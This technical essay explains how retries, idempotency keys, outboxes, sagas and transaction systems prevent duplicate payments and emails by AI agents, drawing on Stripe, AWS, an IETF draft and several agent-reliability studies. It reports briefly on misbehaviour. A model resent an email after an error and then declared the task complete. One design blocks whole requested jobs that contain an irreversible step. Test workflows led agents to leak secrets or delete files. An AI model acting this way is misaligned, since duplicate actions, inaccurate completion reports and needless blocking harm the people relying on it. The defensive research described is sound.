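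*Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (Featonby, 2021) describes the same requirement at Amazon, where recording the key and making every related change must be a single all-or-nothing operation. A database transaction covers only the data in that database, so it can't undo an email or a transfer at another company's bank.

### What Stripe and AWS promise

A client also needs to know how long a service stores a key and what the service does after an error. Large providers differ on both.

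Stripe, a payments company, has different rules for the two generations of its API. In the older one, API v1, Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* warns that a request with a deleted key counts as new. If a client reuses a key that Stripe still has stored but changes the parameters, Stripe returns an error. If the first request is still running, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells the client to wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment.

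API v1 also saves errors. Suppose the request for the $500 payment returns status code 500, which means something went wrong on Stripe's side and the money may or may not have moved. Retrying with the same key returns the same saved error for as long as Stripe keeps it, while retrying with a new key might pay the supplier twice. Stripe advises looking up the payment and checking its notifications before doing anything else. It also recommends attaching a local identifier, such as the invoice number, when creating a payment, to make the payment easier to find. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, the client should stop retrying with any key and, if necessary, contact Stripe support.

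If Stripe rejects a request before starting work on it, perhaps because of an invalid parameter or too many requests, it doesn't save the error, so the client can fix the problem and try again.

API v2 handles failures differently. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, if a client repeats a failed request within 30 days, Stripe reruns the part that failed and returns a new response. If the first request succeeded, Stripe makes no further changes. Rerunning the failed part is more useful to a client that wants the payment to go through, but Stripe has to know which parts of the failed request took effect.

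AWS calls its keys client tokens. They matter most for requests that create something, such as starting a virtual server (an "instance") on its EC2 service. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* specifies an IdempotentParameterMismatch error for a request that reuses a token with different parameters. A token works only within one geographic Region or, for some requests, one Availability Zone inside a Region. A client that times out in one Region and sends the same request to another can get two instances, even with the same token.

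Featonby explains that Amazon asks for a token because a customer may want two identical instances, so identical requests are not always repeats. Amazon answers a repeat with a response that has the same meaning as the original response, because an "already exists" error would leave the customer unsure whose request had created the instance.

This holds even if someone has since terminated the instance. EC2 responds to a late repeat with a description of the terminated instance and doesn't launch a replacement. EC2 stores the token for the life of the instance and a further interval so that it can recognize these repeats.

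ECS, the AWS service for running packaged programs called containers, keeps tokens for less time. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency* gives the lifetime of a token for the RunTask request as 24 hours or the life of the task plus one hour, whichever is shorter. The token for a task that stops after five minutes therefore lasts at most 65 minutes.

| Service | How long a key lasts | Where it counts | Repeat after a server error |
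|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe API v1 | At least 24 hours | One account | Returns the saved error |
| Stripe API v2 | 30 days | One API in one account or test environment | Runs the failed work again |
| EC2, launching instances | The life of the instance plus an interval | One Region or Availability Zone | AWS recommends retrying |
| ECS, running tasks | 24 hours, or the life of the task plus one hour if shorter | One cluster | AWS recommends retrying |

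Unlike Stripe's older interface, Powertools, a set of AWS software components for developers, deletes the record of a failed attempt so that a retry runs from the start. This is convenient if the failed attempt changed nothing, but if it moved $500 before failing, the retry will move another $500 unless something else stops it.

### A standard still in draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common format for idempotency keys for more than five years. The IETF's *I-D Action* (2021) announced the first working-group version in July 2021. Jena and Dalal (2025) published a later version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, in October 2025. It expired in April 2026, and the next version, number 08, didn't appear until 22 October 2026. Version 08 is still a working-group draft and expires on 25 April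 2027.

Jena and colleagues propose that clients send the key in an HTTP header called Idempotency-Key, the name Stripe already uses. They recommend a random identifier and specify three error codes:

- **400** if the service requires a key and the client didn't send one.
- **409** if the first request with that key is still running.
- **422** if the client reuses a key with different contents.

To check the contents, a service can save a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum, instead of the whole request. The draft also covers the risk that, if keys are easy to guess, an attacker could send another customer's key and receive that customer's saved response. The service can prevent this by combining the key with something only it knows about the client.

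The draft leaves each service to decide how long keys last and to publish its policy. It also doesn't choose between Stripe's two approaches to server errors, so client developers must check each service's documentation. Even if the IETF adopts the draft, the right way for a client to handle a 500 error will still depend on the service.

Jena and colleagues list nine organisations that they associate with the proposed header and ten that use other mechanisms for the same purpose. For example, PayPal calls its header PayPal-Request-Id, and Square puts the key in the request body. The IETF has not verified the list, but about three-quarters of the entries are in payments, billing or banking, which suggests that keys have been adopted mainly in those sectors.

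### Inbox and outbox

A database transaction can also protect messages that travel through a queue. In the outbox pattern, a program saves an outgoing message in its own database before sending it. For the invoice, this works as follows:

1. In one transaction, the accounting program sets the invoice to "approved" and adds a payment message to a table called the outbox.
2. A separate program, the relay, reads the outbox and sends the message to the broker.
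3. When the broker confirms receipt, the relay deletes the message from the outbox.

Without an outbox, the accounting program could approve the invoice and crash before sending the message, leaving the supplier unpaid. If it sent the message first, the supplier could be paid even if the approval then failed. Leach warns that programmers often overlook this risk with Kafka, because sending a message succeeds so reliably that it feels like part of the transaction.

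The relay can still crash between steps 2 and 3 and send the message again after restarting. An outbox therefore gives at-least-once delivery, so the receiving worker has to filter out repeats.

The inbox pattern does this with another table, called the inbox. The worker adds the message's identifier to the inbox in the same transaction as its database changes, then acknowledges the message. If the message arrives again, the uniqueness constraint rejects the identifier, and the worker acknowledges the copy without repeating the work. In another version, the worker saves the whole message, acknowledges it and processes it later.

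Helland considers it easiest for an application when one transaction covers receiving a message, changing the database and queuing any outgoing messages. Few systems offer this, because the queue and the database are usually separate products. Inboxes and outboxes provide much of the same protection using ordinary database tables.

The identifier has to come from the original producer, because a broker such as Pub/Sub gives two copies of one invoice different IDs. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* recommends that publishers put a token in each message, and that consumers track the tokens and pass them to any service they call. The worker's inbox can't cover the $500 payment, which happens at the payment company, but the worker can send the company the same token as its idempotency key.

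### Completion records in RIFL

*Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes RIFL, a system from researchers at Stanford University and the technology company NEC that builds this kind of record into a storage system. RIFL is designed to turn at-least-once remote calls into exactly-once ones and so provide linearizability, the strongest form of consistency, in which each operation appears to happen at a single moment between the request and the reply. Reviewing the paper in *Paper review*, muratbuffalo (2016) summarizes the problem as "at least once + idempotence != exactly-once". A late copy of an idempotent request can overwrite a newer change, as in the example of the disputed invoice.

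Birrell and Nelson's server kept only the last sequence number from each caller. RIFL durably saves the result of each call in a completion record, so a repeated call gets the original result even after a crash. If the storage system moves an object to another machine, its completion records move with it. This solves the problem Helland described, where a retry reaches a server that has no record of the first attempt.

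RIFL also has a more careful way to delete old records. As redixhumayun (2023) explains, the server can discard a completion record once the client has acknowledged the result. Each client holds a lease, a time-limited registration that it must keep renewing, and the server refuses the client's requests if the lease expires. Under Stripe's API v1, by contrast, a very late retry can count as a new payment. Refusing the retry might leave an invoice unpaid, but it prevents a duplicate payment.

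Lee and colleagues report that RIFL added less than 5%, about 500 nanoseconds, to response times in a research database called RAMCloud, and could keep records for a million clients. But a payment company using RIFL would need every client to maintain a lease, so keys that expire after a fixed time are easier to offer to outside customers.

### How keys fail

The simplest mistake is to generate a new key for each retry. The service then treats the retry as a new request, and both payments go through. Stripe's client software can generate a key and reuse it for its own automatic retries, but an application that restarts or retries with a new call has to supply the original key itself. Stripe therefore advises saving the key where it will survive a restart.

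Saving the key helps only while the service still stores it. Chargebee, a billing company, keeps keys for only 30 minutes, while an SQS worker can hold a message for up to 12 hours. Leach suggests keeping keys for about 72 hours, so that if a bug breaks requests on a Friday, developers can fix it on Monday and safely finish the work. With a 24-hour limit, the service could process an invoice that spent that weekend in a dead letter queue as a new payment when someone redrove it.

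Two different requests can also get the same key, as happens when SQS hashes the message bodies of two invoices with identical text. If a company builds each key from the supplier's name and the amount, the service responds to a second $500 invoice from the same supplier by returning the saved receipt for the first, without paying the second. Comparing parameters doesn't catch the mistake if they are identical too, so the company believes it has paid both invoices. Stripe suggests a shopping cart's ID as a possible source for a key, which works as long as each cart leads to only one charge.

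A key that includes too much detail has the opposite problem, because small changes between attempts produce different keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing a key for each agent action from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a "timestamp bucket". If each bucket lasts ten minutes and the agent retries after 30 seconds, about 5% of retries fall into the next bucket and get a new key. For a delay *d* shorter than the bucket length *W*, the chance is *d*/*W*. Longer buckets reduce this risk but make it more likely that two genuine payments share a key. AWS advises against using timestamps as keys, partly because clocks on different machines differ. Using the invoice number would avoid both problems here, though not every agent action has such an obvious identifier.

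Finally, a key has no effect if the last service in the chain ignores it. Jena and colleagues note that a client can send the header to any service but can't assume the service will respect it. Leach's example is a ride-booking application that charges customers through Stripe. Because both services recognise keys, if the application's server crashes while waiting for Stripe, the next attempt sends Stripe the same key and the customer pays once.

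Many services don't accept idempotency keys. In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven types of write that are unsafe to repeat accept one, and Li considers that ratio generous compared with many real services. Brooker (2014) calls idempotence the simplest practical answer to repeated tasks but suspects that no general solution exists for every kind of side effect. Leach advises that if a request to a service without keys times out, the caller should mark the operation as failed and not retry it, even though it may have succeeded.

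## How an agent's actions differ from database writes

Most remedies for repeated requests rely on database transactions, which guarantee four properties known as ACID. Atomicity means that either all of a transaction's changes happen or none do, consistency means that the data still obeys its rules afterwards, isolation means that simultaneous transactions don't interfere with each other, and durability means that a committed change survives a crash. When an agent pays a $500 invoice and emails the receipt, both effects happen outside its owner's databases, so these guarantees don't cover them.

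### A crash between the log and the email

Suppose the harness logs the agent's actions in its own database. When the agent emails the receipt, the harness can update the log before or after the email goes out.

| Order | State after a crash between the two steps | Result if the harness trusts the log |
|---|---|---|
| Log the email, then send it | The log lists an email that never went out | The supplier gets no receipt |
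| Send the email, then log it | The email went out, but the log has no entry | The supplier gets two receipts |

Researchers who study crash recovery call this the output commit problem. A program can restore its own state from a saved copy, but it can't restore the outside world to match. The usual examples are a printer, which can't take back a printed page, and a cash machine, which can't take back banknotes. The standard rule is to release output only from a state that the program can recover after a crash. For an agent, that means saving an entry such as "about to send the receipt" before sending the email. After a crash, the entry shows that the harness was about to send the email, but not whether it did. That is enough for the payment, because the harness can save the idempotency key in the same entry and repeat the request with it, but not for an email service that accepts no key.

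Databases can solve this problem among themselves with two-phase commit. A coordinator first asks each database to prepare, which means saving the change and guaranteeing that it can be completed. If they all agree, the coordinator tells them to commit, and otherwise it tells them to abort. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that manages agents' tool calls as transactions, notes that ordinary web services, mail servers and file operations have no "prepare" step, and that software above the tools can't add one. Card payments come closer, because many services can reserve $500 and collect it later, but the request to collect can still time out.

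This difference remains even when agents store their own data in a transactional system. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a system in which each record in a shared store commits atomically, but emails and payments go out one by one while the operation is still running. Aborting the commit doesn't retract them. One tool call might also send its email before saving its change, while another saves first, so the order of changes in the store may not match the order in which people received the emails.

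### What an abort can undo

A database can abort a transaction because it has either kept the old values or not yet applied the new ones. After sending a mistaken email, an agent can only send another asking the recipient to ignore the first, which leaves the recipient with two messages instead of none. A refund similarly adds a second entry to the supplier's bank statement. Li's count isn't adjusted for later corrections, so it still includes the extra payment.

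Undoing changes on the agent's own computer is easier, but it depends on what the software saved beforehand. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) undid the failed step in five kinds of failed agent run and checked whether the work could continue, with 15 trials per method. Two standard commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to files, left a median of 73 differences, and the work couldn't continue in any trial. Adding a clean-up command removed the leftover files, but three trials still failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions. Their own system, Cordon, had made the agent work on a separate copy, which it discarded in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the work continued in all 15 trials.

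Rollback cannot recall a sent email, and few agent systems can undo even their own changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

### Accidental and intended repeats

A database write usually identifies what it changes. A command to set invoice 1047 to "approved" refers to one row, and if a program tries to create invoice 1047 twice, a uniqueness constraint rejects the second attempt. A request to pay a supplier $500 identifies the recipient and the amount but not the reason.

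An agent can repeat an action with a different request, as when it pays an invoice by card, gets a timeout and then pays the same invoice by bank transfer. Identical requests can also both be correct, so comparing requests doesn't reliably identify duplicates. Emails are especially hard to compare because a model may word a message differently when it writes it again.

Li handles intended repeats by giving each effect a required count. A task succeeds if every effect reaches its required count and no unrelated record is damaged. It is exactly-once successful if, in addition, no effect exceeds its required count. Let *r* be the number of $500 payments the company owes and *x* the number made. If *x* = 2, one payment is a duplicate when there is one invoice (*r* = 1), but both are correct when there are two (*r* = 2). The payment service might have the same records in both cases, because *r*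 depends on what the company wanted.

A key therefore has to represent the purpose of an action. Several of Atomix's tool connectors instead build keys from identifiers for the agent's run, the step and the branch of the plan. These keys can catch a repeat within one run. But if an employee sees no confirmation and starts a second run for the same invoice, the new run identifier produces a new key. Atomix's connector for online orders builds its key from the order itself, which would stay the same across runs.

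### Other people act on what they see

Isolation usually hides a database transaction's changes from other users until it commits, so if the transaction aborts, no one has acted on them. If an agent pays a supplier $500 twice, the supplier can see the second payment as soon as it arrives. The supplier's software might match that payment to a different invoice and release goods that the company hasn't paid for, and refunding the money later wouldn't bring the goods back.

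Such a correction can take a lot of work, as it did in a case at Santander UK that involved no AI agent. On Christmas Day 2021, the bank made about 75,000 payments a second time on behalf of roughly 2,000 business customers, sending out £130 million of its own money. It blamed a scheduling problem and said none of those customers had lost anything.

The extra payments averaged about £1,700, and many went to accounts at other banks. Santander had to ask those banks to help recover the money. According to press reports at the time, some banks were reluctant to take it from customers who had already spent it, because this could push those customers into overdraft. If the duplicates had been uncommitted writes in Santander's own database, Santander could have aborted them without contacting anyone.

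### Four classes of action

An agent's tools differ in what happens if an action runs twice and in what the agent can do if the action was a mistake. Repeating a naturally idempotent action has no further effect. A reversible action has an exact inverse, so the agent can restore the earlier state. A compensable action has only an approximate remedy, such as a cancellation that costs a fee. An irreversible action has no remedy that removes its effect.

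| Action | If it runs twice | If it was a mistake | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an invoice to "approved" | Nothing more changes | Set the old status again | Naturally idempotent |
| Add a line to a file in a private workspace | The file has the line twice | Restore a saved copy | Reversible |
| Book a hotel room | The company has two rooms | Cancel, perhaps for a fee | Compensable |
| Pay a supplier $500 | The supplier has an extra $500 | Ask for a refund | Compensable |
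| Email a receipt | The supplier gets two emails | Send a correction | Irreversible |

An action can belong to two classes. For example, deleting a file is naturally idempotent, and it is also irreversible if there is no backup. An idempotency key makes a payment safe to repeat, but if the agent paid the wrong supplier, the company still needs a refund.

An action's class also depends on the tool contract, which specifies how the tool handles idempotency keys, checks and undoing. Mohammadi and colleagues treat a money transfer as irreversible, like an email. But they put payment services that store idempotency keys in a separate class, which their system handles much like reversible actions. The same $500 transfer can therefore fall into different classes depending on which service the agent uses.

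Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn this kind of classification into a score between 0 and 1. A person first lists how each tool's effects can be undone and assigns a weight *w* for confidence in that entry. The tool then falls into one of five tiers:

1. An action with an exact inverse scores *w*.
2. An action that is reversible under a stated condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if not.
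3. An action with a partial remedy scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* represents the loss, such as a cancellation fee.
4. An action that irreversibly uses something up scores 0.
5. An action with an outside side effect, such as a message, scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. If a refund had *w* = 1 and *l* = 0.05, the payment would score 0.95. Adding the receipt email would lower the whole job's score to 0, so POLAR would block it, even though the company had asked for both the payment and the email.

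Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the score of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 0.29 to 0.47, but the score of the strongest model fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Kang and colleagues caution that task scores don't directly measure how much harm POLAR prevented. An agent whose job includes sending emails can't do that job if every irreversible action is blocked, so the classes are more useful for deciding when the agent should act and how it should recover.

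### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas to keep long-running database transactions from making other users wait. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones, each of which commits on its own. Each small transaction *T*ᵢ has a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ that offsets its effects. If *T*ⱼ fails, the program runs the compensating transactions for the earlier steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁.

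For a trip, *T*₁ might book a flight, *T*₂ a hotel and *T*₃ a train. If there are no train seats, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller ends up with no bookings, but may have paid two cancellation fees. A saga also lacks isolation, because the airline and the hotel can see their bookings before the whole trip is confirmed.

This design assumes that the failed step had no effect, but a step that times out may have succeeded. If the train booking succeeded but its reply was lost, the program cancels the hotel and the flight and leaves the traveller with a train ticket. Cancelling the train as well would be safer, but the cancellation can reach the train company before a slow booking request has finished. The company then finds nothing to cancel, and the booking goes through afterwards.

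Compensation can go wrong in other ways too. If a refund request times out and the agent repeats it, $1,000 might come back instead of $500, so the refund needs an idempotency key different from the payment's. Some compensations fail completely, for example because the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. The program then can't finish the task or undo the steps it has completed, and a person has to resolve what's left.

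Software can at least report the effects it fails to undo. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 600 trials of Atomix, injecting compensation failures at a rate of 30%. Atomix left uncorrected effects in 43 trials and labelled all 43 correctly. In another 600 trials with labelling turned off, 36 had uncorrected effects, and Atomix recorded all 36 as clean.

### Sagas for agents

The programmer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so the software has to determine what the agent did and how to undo it.

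*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has language models draw up a plan in which each operation has a compensation. Separate agents check for mistakes, and the system keeps a record of completed actions outside the models' memory. If a booking fails, SagaLLM runs the compensations and revises the affected part of the plan. Chang and Geng say this restores the original state, although cancelling a flight in their travel example incurs fees.

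SagaLLM tested the idea in March 2025 on four planning problems, including one about getting friends to a wedding. In that problem, traffic gets worse at 1:00 pm. DeepSeek R1, one of the models compared, produced a new schedule in which a friend named Pat left for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had arrived there by 12:40. A model that loses track of completed actions like this could also pay an invoice twice, and SagaLLM's permanent record is meant to prevent such mistakes. But these were scheduling exercises with no real bookings, so they didn't test whether cancellations would work. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

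Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the model less responsibility for recovery. Their software records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC goes through three stages:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool.
3. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse order and compensates for the completed calls.

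RAC then reports to the agent what it undid. To find a compensation, RAC first checks the developer's settings and then the tool's description. If neither specifies one, it queries a language model.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with ordinary agents, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their hardest task, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agents in none. When they repeated the task with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems reliably.

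In one test from the comparison, run without the usual limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. With real bookings, each compensation would have been another request to an outside company. Perera and colleagues had to repair the published SagaLLM code to run it, so the original design might behave differently.

For the $500 invoice, all three stages of RAC carry risks. The published algorithm doesn't check whether a failed call took effect before retrying it, so a payment that succeeded without a reply could go through again. Switching to an alternative tool could be worse, because a bank transfer service has no access to the card company's idempotency keys. If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing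 text on a screen, have no inverse. But the rule also covers sending emails, which has side effects and can't be reversed. They leave better ways of handling such tools to future work.

### Holding actions back

Atomix and Cordon delay risky actions until the rest of the task has succeeded, to avoid having to compensate for them. This is similar to the outbox pattern.

In Atomix, a developer writes a small connector for each tool, stating which class the tool's effects belong to and what they change. File edits and refundable bookings happen immediately, with a compensating action ready in case the task fails. Atomix queues emails and transfers, notifies the agent that they are queued, and carries them out only when the transaction commits.

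Atomix also makes transactions wait for earlier work on the same data. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that marks its place in the order of work. Each resource *r*, such as an invoice, has a counter called frontier(*r*), which advances only when all earlier transactions on that resource have finished. *T* can commit only if frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource it has read or changed. Suppose one agent is marking an invoice as disputed while another prepares to pay it. The payment waits until the first agent has finished. Atomix then detects that the invoice has changed since the second agent read it, cancels the payment, and lets that agent start again.

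Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with 500 messages that should not have gone out because the task had failed or changed.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction system | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with emails in the wrong class | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on the developer's classification.

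Mohammadi and colleagues also ran customer service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. This rate is far higher than a normal service would have, and they present it as a stress test. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. Restoring a saved state and running again completed 16, so the test doesn't show an advantage over that method. No other method completed more than two.

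The gate causes a problem when one action depends on another. While the $500 transfer is waiting, the agent has no receipt to put in the email. The developer would have to put the payment and the email in separate transactions, or let the payment go first. Even if both could wait together, Atomix would have to release them one after the other, and the email could still fail after the payment had gone through. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions took effect.

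Cordon delays an agent's actions until it has checked the whole task against the user's instructions and the agent's permissions. Until then, the agent edits copies of files, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Cordon also tracks how each result was used, so the check can take into account, for example, that a summary came from a file containing a password. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An agent without Cordon carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. These security tests didn't measure repeated payments.

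Cordon's rules for restarting after a crash are more relevant to duplicates. An action still waiting in the outbox stays there. If Cordon had already sent the action, it resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise marks it for review or compensation. This avoids an automatic second payment, but it can leave an invoice unpaid while someone investigates. Holding an action back only postpones the output commit problem, because once the request leaves the outbox, its outcome is as uncertain as it would be for any other sender.

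Both systems cover only the tool calls that pass through them. If an agent can also pay invoices through a web browser that Atomix doesn't control, the gate has no effect on those payments.

### Trying again from a clean copy

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) reinterprets all four ACID properties for agents. In its version, atomicity requires that an agent's effects become visible only after the necessary steps and checks have succeeded. Consistency allows different runs to follow different reasoning as long as the committed result meets the task's requirements. Isolation keeps agents from disrupting each other's work, and durability means saving results and evidence outside the model's temporary memory.

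One data analysis system follows these principles. Its agent works in short units, exploring the data, running code and checking the result in each. If the check fails, the system discards the unit's files, removes the failed attempt from the agent's memory and retries up to twice. On 104 data analysis tasks, one model averaged 74.6% with this system, compared with 64.0% with Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. In a smaller test on environmental data, letting failed attempts affect later work reduced the score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

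Discarding a failed attempt works well when the attempt only produced files. If a unit included the $500 payment and failed its check three times, the supplier could receive $1,500, and the agent would have a harder time noticing because the failed attempts had been removed from its memory. Sun and colleagues didn't test payments or emails. They suggest that reusable agent skills should include idempotency keys, logs written before each action, and automatic compensation. These safeguards would be necessary before anyone used this approach for invoices.

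### When an action is just a database write

One objection to this machinery is that many agent actions are ordinary database writes. An agent that updates a customer's address, opens a support ticket or approves an invoice changes rows in a table. If the company owns the database, a developer can save the key and the change in one transaction. Even a payment is an entry in a bank's ledger, and the bank may accept keys too.

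Li proves that repeating a request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives makes it take effect exactly once in all five outcome states studied. The proof requires the service to carry out the request for each key at most once, return the original outcome for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

Mohammadi and colleagues also conclude that keys alone are enough when the only problem is duplicate delivery. In one test, they delivered 10% of tool calls twice. An agent with no transaction system completed 73% of its tasks cleanly, and one using Atomix, which attaches a key to every effect, completed 67%. With 30 tasks each, that difference could easily be chance. The tools in this test changed orders in a simulated shop, and many such changes probably do nothing the second time. Duplicates mattered much more in an artificial test with a 30% fault rate, where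 Atomix finished cleanly every time and four alternatives finished cleanly in 12% to 18% of runs.

Crash tests also support this. Mohammadi and colleagues stopped Atomix 50 times at each of four points while it was using a small local database, and no effect happened twice. They don't claim the same protection for a system spread over several machines.

The old remedies are therefore enough when the key identifies the purpose of the action and either the developer controls the database or the outside service offers an equivalent guarantee.

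Some database writes also have effects outside the database. Accounting software might email a supplier when an agent marks an invoice "paid". Marking it twice leaves the same value in the table, but the supplier gets two emails if the software sends one for every update rather than only when the value changes. A developer needs to check what other programs do in response to the write before classifying the agent's tool as idempotent.

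## Where an agent's repeated tool calls come from

An agent's request to make a $500 payment passes through several pieces of software on its way to the payment service, and each can send it again. The model can also make the request twice, and a second agent can make the same payment independently. Only some of these repeats appear in the model's conversation history.

### Six places where a payment can repeat

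Suppose a company's accounting system starts an agent whenever an invoice arrives, using a queue or a webhook (an HTTP request that one service sends to another to report an event). The model produces a tool call to pay the invoice. The harness passes the call to a tool wrapper, the code that runs the tool and handles its errors. The tool then uses an HTTP client to contact the payment service.

| Layer | What can make it repeat the payment | What the model sees |
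|---|---|---|
| Queue or webhook | No acknowledgement of the first delivery | A new task, with no record of the first run |
| HTTP client | A timeout or server error | Only the final response |
| Tool wrapper | An error from the tool | Only the final result |
| Harness | A bug, or a restart from saved state | One result or both, depending on the harness |
| Model | A decision to call the tool again | Its earlier call, if that is still in the history |
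| Second agent | An assignment that duplicates the first agent's | Nothing about the first agent's call, unless they share records |

Webhook senders often retry when they get no acknowledgement, much as a broker redelivers a message. If the company's software acknowledges the webhook only after the agent has finished, a retry can start a second run while a slow first run is still going, as with the 42-second payments in SQS.

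HTTP clients often retry failed requests automatically. AWS's *Retry behavior* says that the client libraries for AWS services do this by default. They treat a network timeout as a temporary error and wait only briefly before retrying.

Tool wrappers can add their own retries. LangChain, a library for building agents, has an optional component that retries a failed tool call up to twice by default. In the JavaScript version, it covers every tool and every kind of error unless the developer narrows it. If a developer adds it because a weather service is unreliable and doesn't narrow it, it will also retry failed calls to the agent's payment tool.

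Some clients send a second copy of a request when nothing has failed. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, describes "hedged requests", in which the client sends a request to one server and later sends the same request to others. It uses the first answer to arrive and cancels the rest. This is a good way to speed up a search, but a payment could be made twice if the cancellation arrives after the second server has moved the money.

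### From three attempts to 27 requests

Retries at different layers multiply. Suppose the model, the tool wrapper and the HTTP client each make up to three attempts:

1. The model makes three tool calls.
2. The wrapper runs the tool three times for each call, which makes nine runs.
3. The client sends three requests for each run, which makes 27 requests.

If the payment service takes 12 seconds and the client waits only 10, every request times out even though the payment succeeds. Without an idempotency key, 27 requests send the supplier $13,500 for a $500 invoice. A queue that allows five deliveries can raise the maximum to 135 requests if none of the runs acknowledges the message.

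When several layers retry, the maximum number of calls is the product of the number of attempts at each layer. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with three tries each, which can multiply the load on a database by 243. In Google's example, three layers each make one attempt and three retries, so one click can cause 64 attempts. Both companies are mainly concerned about overload, because the extra requests can stop a struggling database from recovering.

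The maximum is rare when failures are occasional, because the attempts stop once an answer gets through. Let *f* be the chance that a request gets no usable answer, and assume that failures are independent and that every layer retries them. The second request goes out with probability *f*, the third with probability *f*², and so on. The expected number of requests is

1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*²⁶ = (1 − *f*²⁷)/(1 − *f*) for *f* < 1.

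This comes to about 1.1 requests if *f* is 0.1, 9.4 if *f* is 0.9, and 27 if every request fails. Stacked retries therefore do most of their damage during an outage, or when a service consistently takes longer than the client's time limit. But even one retry at one layer can pay the supplier twice.

An idempotency key protects only against repeats made below the point where the software creates it. In the example above, assuming that the payment service recognises keys, the limits are:

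| When the software creates a new key | Most payments possible |
|---|---|
| For every HTTP request | 27 |
| For every run of the tool | 9 |
| For every tool call by the model | 3 |
| Once for the invoice | 1 |

The Amazon Builders' Library generally recommends retrying at a single point in the stack for operations that use few resources, but notes that retrying only at the top can waste work the lower layers have already done. For the payment, turning off retries in the client and the wrapper would reduce the maximum from 27 requests to three, all from the model's own tool calls.

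Retry budgets are another defence against overload. Google suggests, for example, allowing a process at most 60 retries a minute, after which it lets requests fail instead of retrying them. This helps keep a database running but does little to prevent duplicate payments, since the first retry may already pay an invoice a second time.

### Repeats beneath the model

Suppose a client's first request pays a supplier $500, but the reply is lost. The client sends the request again, which pays the supplier another $500, and receives a receipt. The conversation now contains one tool call and one receipt, exactly as it would after a normal payment, so the model has no reason to check for a duplicate. Li tested hidden retries like these, which cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%.

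When all the hidden attempts fail, the model gets an error, but the history shows only one failed tool call when there could have been nine requests. A model instructed to try a payment no more than twice could follow that instruction and still cause 18 requests.

Instructions in the prompt can influence only the model's own calls. An instruction to check for an earlier payment before repeating one doesn't help if the HTTP client repeats the request first. The instruction also might not apply when a repeated webhook starts a new run, because the model in that run has no record of an earlier payment. It would have to check for one before its first attempt.

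### Reading a timeout as a failure

The model itself also causes repeats when it assumes an error means that nothing happened. Li gives an example in which GPT-5.4 mini had to announce a software release. The job included publishing posts, opening a ticket and sending an email. The simulated mail service sent the email but returned a 500 error. In its next call, the model sent the same email again, although it had a tool for searching the Sent folder. It then reported the task as completed.

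This was a single run by GPT-5.4 mini, one of the weaker models in Li's study, so it illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is. The mistake is easy to make because error messages are often worded as if the action failed. "Payment request timed out", for example, means only that the client stopped waiting, and the payment may still have gone through.

Timeouts can also happen when every machine is healthy. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's engineers set time limits for calls between its services by choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and using the response time that 99.9% of requests meet. A company that made 10,000 payments a month under such a limit would get about ten timeouts from requests that were just slow. If the agent repeated each one without a key, it would overpay suppliers by about $5,000 a month.

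A request can continue for some time after its sender has given up, especially if it passes through several servers. Google gives an example that works equally well for a payment:

- **Second 0:** The harness sends the request with a 10-second limit.
- **Second 8:** The first server passes it to a second server, but gives that server a new 20-second limit.
- **Second 10:** The harness gives up and the model gets a timeout message.
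- **Second 13:** The second server starts work on the payment.

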